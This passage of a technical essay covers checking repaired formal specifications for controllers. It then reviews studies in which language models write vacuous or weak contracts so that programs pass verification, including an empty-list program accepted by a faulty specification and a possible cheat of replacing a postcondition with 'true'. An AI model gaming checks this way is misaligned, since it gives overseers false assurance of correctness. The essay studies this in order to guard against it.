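If A has a 50% chance of being permitted and B and C each have a 60% chance, A scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while B and C each score 0.5. The robot therefore asks about A first, and if the answer is no, it doesn't need to ask anything else.

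This rule can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely. If A has a 90% chance of being permitted and B and C have a 10% chance each, it starts with A and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which estimates how many more questions each outcome would take, starts with B and needs 2.09. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the best possible number of questions. Computing the best question exactly took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule.

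Asking a person whether to relax a constraint leaves the decision with someone who can judge what the constraint is for, but it takes time. A robot in front of a carpet can wait for an answer, but the mine pump has to be on or off at the next step. Its operator would have to decide before the hazards occur together, which means ranking the clauses in advance.

The wording of the question also determines how much the answer permits. Zhang and colleagues mention that a user might allow a change only under certain conditions, such as leaving interior doors open while the exterior doors stay closed, but for simplicity their methods treat each feature as either free to change or not. If the hotel robot asks "May I cross the hall?", a "yes" therefore has the same effect as deleting the hall clause. If it could ask "May I cross the hall while the corridor is closed?", a "yes" would only add an exception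 to the clause.

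## Checking a repaired specification before it is used

Könighofer and colleagues call a specification sound if every correct system satisfies it, and complete if no incorrect system does. An unrealizable specification is unsound whenever a correct system exists. Loosening a specification can only help its soundness and harm its completeness, because it still admits every system it admitted before, and usually more. A realizability check tests neither property, since a specification would also pass if one of its assumptions were replaced with "false".

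Six checks, done in order, can show what was lost in a repair. The author looks for newly allowed behaviour, narrows the repair where possible, checks that the narrower version is not empty, measures what it still allows, watches for that behaviour in use, and gets a named person to accept the loss.

### 1. Find a trace that only the repair allows

A satisfiability solver can search for a trace that satisfies the repaired specification but breaks an original clause. For the mine pump, such a trace exists after every repair, because no pump setting satisfies both clauses when high water and methane occur together. A more useful search is for a clause broken at a step with at most one hazard. The trace must also satisfy the start and drainage assumptions. Otherwise the solver may return one in which the environment breaks an assumption and the controller has no obligations left.

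| Repair | Shortest trace that breaks an old clause at a step with at most one hazard |
|---|---|
| Water clause deleted | High water alone at the second step, pump off |
| Methane clause deleted | Methane alone at the second step, pump on |
| "High water without methane requires the pump" | None |
| "If water is high and the pump was already on, the pump stays on" | High water alone at the second step, pump off |
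| "Methane requires the pump to be off eventually" | Methane alone at the second step, pump on, then off for good |
| Both clauses kept, never-both assumption added | Both hazards at the second step, then high water alone with the pump off |

An author could easily miss the last trace. If the query ruled out double hazards for the whole run, the solver would find no problem with the never-both assumption, because that assumption releases the controller from its requirements only after a double hazard has occurred.

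A result of "none" covers every possible trace, which no number of test runs could do. But the check compares the repair only with the old clauses, and only in terms of three variables. Pumping a dry mine never appears in the results because the old clauses allowed it too.

### 2. Put the deleted clause back where it causes no conflict

If the author has deleted the water clause, the next step is to restore it only for cases where the water is high and there is no methane, then test realizability again. Georgescu and colleagues report that the specification remains realizable with this narrower clause, so deleting the whole clause removed more than necessary.

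For a larger specification, the author may not know which situations cause the conflict. A tool can split the deleted clause into one piece for each situation it covers, then try restoring the pieces one at a time, keeping each one that leaves the specification realizable. One pass is enough, because a piece that makes the specification unrealizable would still do so after more pieces are restored. The water clause has two pieces, and the tool restores the one for high water alone but not the one for the double hazard. A clause with five further yes-or-no conditions has 32 pieces. If some pieces conflict with each other, the result depends on the order in which the tool tries them.

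This method fails when the conflict doesn't occur at any particular moment. The bus arbiter must serve every request and must grant nothing while the bus is locked, and these requirements conflict only if the lock lasts forever. Suppose the author deletes the ban on grants during a lock, and a tool splits the ban according to which devices are requesting the bus. Every piece fails, because the environment can lock the bus and hold that combination of requests forever. The tool would report that the entire ban must be deleted, although the author could keep all of it by assuming that every lock eventually ends.

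### 3. Test whether the pass is empty

A restored clause may pass only because the controller can break an assumption. The role-swapping test described for assumptions detects this. The mine pump specification with the narrowed water clause passes because the controller cannot break the remaining assumptions, which the environment can always satisfy by sending neither hazard. Georgescu and colleagues' top-ranked repair fails the test.

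A clause can also be vacuous, meaning it holds only because its condition never arises. Suppose an author adds "in a double hazard, the pump is off" to the original specification but leaves the never-both assumption in place. No trace that satisfies the assumption contains a double hazard, so the new clause changes nothing. Someone reading the list of clauses would still think it covered the emergency. A solver can detect this by checking whether any trace satisfies the assumptions and contains the condition.

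The controller may also be able to prevent the condition from occurring. To test for this, the author can temporarily add a guarantee that the condition never occurs. If the specification is still realizable, some controller can satisfy it without ever triggering the clause.

| Clause | Can a controller keep its condition from arising? |
|---|---|
| High water without methane requires the pump. | No, the environment can send high water alone at the second step. |
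| If water is high and the pump was already on, the pump stays on. | Yes, by never switching the pump on. |
| The robot is never in the hall unless the corridor is blocked. | Yes, once it has parked a trolley in the corridor. |

The hotel robot needs time to move the trolley, so its temporary guarantee has to be that the condition stops arising after some step. These tests establish only what can happen in the model, and a condition that can arise there may never arise in the mine.

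### 4. Search for the worst behaviour that the repair allows

The author can turn the old clauses into a score, with one point for each step at which a clause is broken, and then look for the permitted controller with the highest score. Suppose water is high in 20 of every 100 steps, methane is present in 10, and both occur together in one. If we ignore the effect of pumping on the water, the worst permitted controllers are as follows.

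| Repair | Steps per 100 at which an old clause can break |
|---|---|
| Exception in either clause | 1 |
| Methane clause deleted | 10 |
| Water clause deleted | 20 |
| Never-both assumption, after the first double hazard | 29 |

No controller can do better than one step in 100, so any rate above that is avoidable. The figures depend on guesses about the mine. Deleting the methane clause ranks better in this table than deleting the water clause, even though it risks an explosion.

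It is often easier to examine the controller that the synthesis tool produced. In *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration*, Ma’ayan, Maoz and Rozi (2022) generate short runs that together contain every pair of variable values the controller can reach. A person then checks the runs for unwanted behaviour. The paper's example is a delivery robot with six variables and more than 8,000 reachable states. Covering all 342 reachable pairs of values takes 21 runs, with 46 states in total.

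To evaluate the method, they took four student-written specifications and an IBM data buffer in three sizes, removed one safety guarantee at a time, and synthesized a controller without it. Then they checked whether any state in the runs broke the missing guarantee. They skipped guarantees that the others made redundant, which they note are common.

The systematic runs exposed between 71% and 93% of the deletions, depending on the specification. Random runs of the same size exposed between 17% and 92%, and did slightly better than the systematic runs on one specification, for a robotic arm. As the buffer grew, the share exposed by random runs fell from 53% to 17%, while the share exposed by systematic runs rose from 83% to 93%.

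These results also suggest that authors can't rely on a controller to keep obeying a safety clause after they delete it. No optimiser was looking for loopholes, yet a synthesis tool's ordinary output usually broke the deleted clause at least once in a small set of runs. However, the study did not measure how often each controller broke the clause, and the deleted clauses had not conflicted with the others. When a deletion went undetected, the controller may have happened to obey the clause, or the runs may have missed a violation.

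If the mine pump's water clause is deleted and the controller never pumps, a single run through the four sensor readings covers every pair of values. High water with the pump off appears as soon as the water is high. But the loophole involves three values (high water, no methane, pump off), so covering all pairs can miss it. A controller with memory might pump out high water on one occasion and ignore it on another. If the runs include only the first occasion, they might still cover the pair "high water, pump off" when high water and methane occur together.

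In a user study, ten pairs of students applied the method to traffic-light specifications that they had already submitted as correct. Nine pairs found new bugs. One pair had confused the variables for left-turning and right-turning vehicles, so a car turned across pedestrians. Another found collisions in runs that started in a special "freeze mode" and stopped them by adding an assumption. The generated runs never violate an assumption, so any assumption that excludes a bad case removes it from the runs, whether or not it can happen at the real junction. A specification repaired by adding an assumption can pass this check for the same reason.

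### 5. Keep the deleted clause as an alarm

A clause that no longer binds the controller can still go into a monitor that watches the system while it runs. To check the water clause, the monitor only has to test at each step whether the water is high while the pump is off. It should log violations during a double hazard, because the author has accepted those, and sound an alarm for any others. If accepted violations also set off the alarm, the operator would soon learn to ignore it.

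If the author narrowed the water clause, the alarm should never sound. If it does, either an assumption has failed, so the specification no longer binds the controller, or the pump is not obeying the controller. If the author deleted the clause instead, the alarm will sound for each avoidable violation, up to 19 times in every 100 steps with the figures above. Frequent double hazards in the log would mean that the author underestimated how common they are when accepting the exception.

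Ma'ayan and colleagues mention that Spectra already prints a warning when the environment violates an assumption. With the never-both assumption, that warning comes at the first double hazard. An alarm based on the old clauses would also show whether the controller misbehaves afterwards.

A flood builds up slowly enough for an operator to respond to an alarm, but an explosion may not. For sudden harms, the clause has to go back into the specification or into a shield. An alarm also needs a moment at which the clause fails, and a liveness clause has no such moment, so the arbiter's author would have to choose a deadline, for example by raising an alarm for any request that has waited 50 steps.

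### 6. Record who accepted the loss

In the mine pump example, someone still has to choose whether to accept the risk of a flood or of an explosion. A written record of that choice, which could be short, lets others question it later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The water clause now applies only when there is no methane. |
| Reason | In a double hazard, the water and methane clauses conflict. |
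| Loss | The mine can flood while methane is present. |
| Rejected alternative | Pump in a double hazard and risk an explosion. |
| Alarm | High water without methane while the pump is off |
| Accepted by | The mine's safety manager, after consulting the crew who work underground |
| Review | If double hazards occur at more than one step in 100 |

The people who bear the loss from a repair should have a say in accepting it. The person who wrote the hotel robot's specification weighed late parcels against carpet cleaning, but the night porter lost sleep. Even if a tool made the repair automatically, a person should fill in the "accepted by" line before the controller runs.

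### Harms that no clause ever named

Suppose the hotel's author deletes the hall clause and runs all six checks. The solver returns a trace in which the robot crosses the hall while the corridor is open. The specification is still realizable if the clause is restored for days when the corridor is open, and the vacuity test finds the trick with the trolley. The worst permitted robot crosses the hall 300 times a month, and the alarm sounds for the 290 crossings on days when the corridor is open. The record includes someone's acceptance of a dirty carpet, but the vase does not appear there or in any of the other results.

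The results can still help somebody decide where to look. The first check shows that the robot can now enter a room it could not enter before, and a person who walks through that room will see the vase and the sofa. A miner shown the mine pump trace "methane alone, pump on" will mention explosions, although they appear in no clause. Before signing the record, the author can take each newly allowed situation to someone who knows the place and ask what else could happen there.

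Watching runs can also expose a harm that no clause mentions. In Ma'ayan and colleagues' example, a delivery robot drops its box if it carries one at top speed, which its designers had not known and no clause covered. Covering every pair of values guaranteed a run with a box at top speed, and the box would fall if the robot carried out that run. A simulation would have shown this only if its programmer already knew about the problem. For the same reason, the students, who tested against simulators they had written themselves, could not discover anything about a real junction.

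### Clauses that were never written

Four of the six checks use the old clause as a reference, so they do not work for a requirement that never became a clause. Most of the recent evidence on this problem concerns language models that write programs together with formal specifications. Each specification is a contract for one program and does not describe behaviour over time. Its main part is the postcondition, which states what must be true of the program's result. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets its contract. If the contract is wrong or incomplete, a program can pass without doing what was required, and the same model may have written both the program and the contract.

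Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method published by another group in 2025. On a standard set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a stated specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. For those without one, the verifier had proved basic properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. On two other problem sets, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs referred to a stated specification.

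A missing reference does not prove that a contract is empty, since a postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful without referring to anything defined elsewhere. A reference can also be worthless, if the condition it refers to is always true. The remaining 3.4% of the accepted programs had some postcondition, but the study does not determine how good those were. The example in the prompt also had no postcondition, so the model was copying what it had been shown. Nobody had dropped a clause, because the prompt never asked for one. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate, not the method itself.

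One example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification defines a condition called "MaxCorrect" that requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. A full specification needs two clauses, one requiring that the result is in the list and the other that nothing in the list is larger. With only the first clause, the program could return 3, and with only the second, it could return a million.

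Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system, which rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to a stated specification. Of the programs it fully verified, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of problems (124 of 1,080) and 14.8% on another (229 of 1,545). These failures do not prove that the specifications were bad, because a program can also fail through an error in translation or in the tests themselves. On the second set, the researchers then applied further checks to the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests, including running each postcondition on right and wrong answers. Only 535 (41%) passed every check. So a correct program can have a contract that would also accept an incorrect one.

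### The empty list that counts as sorted

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It had two clauses:

- For every number x, x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result.
- The result is in increasing order.

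A model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. For the input 5, 3, 5, the intended result is 3, 5. If the result is empty, "5 is in the result" is false, and so is "5 is in the input and occurs once in the result", because 5 occurs zero times in the result. The first clause requires the two statements to be both true or both false for each number. With an empty result, both are false for every number, so the clause holds. An empty list is also sorted.

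The mistake is that the clause uses "occurs once in the result" to help decide whether a number belongs in the result. It therefore accepts any selection of distinct numbers from the input. For the input 5, 3, 5, it accepts four results: the empty list, 3 alone, 5 alone, and 3 followed by 5. The test case that accompanies the specification has six distinct numbers, so the clauses accept 64 results, only one of which is right.

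The specification doesn't require every number in the input to appear in the result. It came from an earlier benchmark that had never stated this requirement properly, so comparing it with an older version would not have helped. A single test would have caught the faulty program. In a manual check of a small sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. In one translation, a model had to supply functions that the original left undefined, and it wrote a text-splitting function that always returns the single word "dummy".

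### Contracts that copy the program's mistakes

A model can also write a contract that is strict but wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written C programs, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three language models each program and its requirement in words, and had them write a contract without telling them whether the program was correct. An incorrect program should fail verification against a contract that is faithful to the requirement. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a contract that the study could classify as faithful.

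The verifier accepted the program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts on incorrect programs. Wang and colleagues classed the contracts in 74 of these attempts as weak (too loose to expose the bug) and in 111 as misled (describing what the faulty program did). They used test cases to classify the contracts, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. Counting the results a contract allows can reveal a weak contract but not a misled one, because a misled contract may allow no more results than a correct one.

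The study's figures give a rough idea of how much a pass is worth.

| Model that wrote the contract | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Effect of a pass on the odds that the program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | × 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | × 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | × 6.9 |

If half of the programs are correct to begin with, a program that passes has a 61%, 67% or 87% chance of being correct, depending on the model. With a human's correct contract, no incorrect program would pass. The percentages may also be too high for cases where one model writes both the program and the contract. People wrote the tested programs, so their errors were independent of the model's. If a model misreads a requirement and then writes both, the program may satisfy the contract even though both are wrong.

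Choosing contracts by pass rate makes this worse. When the programs were correct, contracts passed in 22.7% of cases if the model saw only the program, 18.5% if it also saw the requirement, and 9.3% if it saw the requirement and only the program's interface. In one case, the program computes the number of cells in a growing diamond shape as 2n(n − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5, shown only the program, copied the formula into the contract, which passed and would have passed even if the formula were wrong. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote a contract describing how the shape grows at each step. This contract was closer to the requirement, but it failed because the verifier could not prove that it matches the formula.

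Over up to three rounds of repair using the verifier's feedback, the number of faithful contracts for incorrect programs rose from 680 to 799 across the three models. For GPT-5.5, however, it fell from 256 to 251, after peaking in the first round. Verification can fail because either the contract or the program is wrong, and a model that wrongly blames the contract will change a good contract to fit a faulty program.

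### Clauses that a model was given

Models seem much less likely to loosen a clause that someone has already written formally. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three models to complete the specifications of 303 C functions so that a verifier would accept them. The models were free to change the contracts, but 87% of the 2,727 results kept an equivalent contract, while 5% strengthened it and 4% weakened it.

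| Form in which the model received the contract | Results | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 909 | 114 |
| Formal contract | 1,818 | 2 |

Only 31% of the results passed verification, so the models usually failed with the contract intact instead of loosening it to pass. The count may miss some losses, because another 47 results from formal contracts changed the meaning in other ways, and most such changes in the study involved duplicate or missing specifications. The researchers' independent judgements of the contracts also agreed only fairly well, mainly because the natural-language descriptions were ambiguous.

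Fan and colleagues judged one answer per prompt, so their results do not show what a model does after verification has failed several times, when deleting a clause would be the easiest way to succeed. Bursuc and colleagues gave their models at least five attempts with error messages. They list replacing a postcondition with "true" as one way a model could cheat, so they do not let the model edit the specification. An author can apply the same rule to a tool that repairs specifications, letting it propose a weaker clause but not adopt it.
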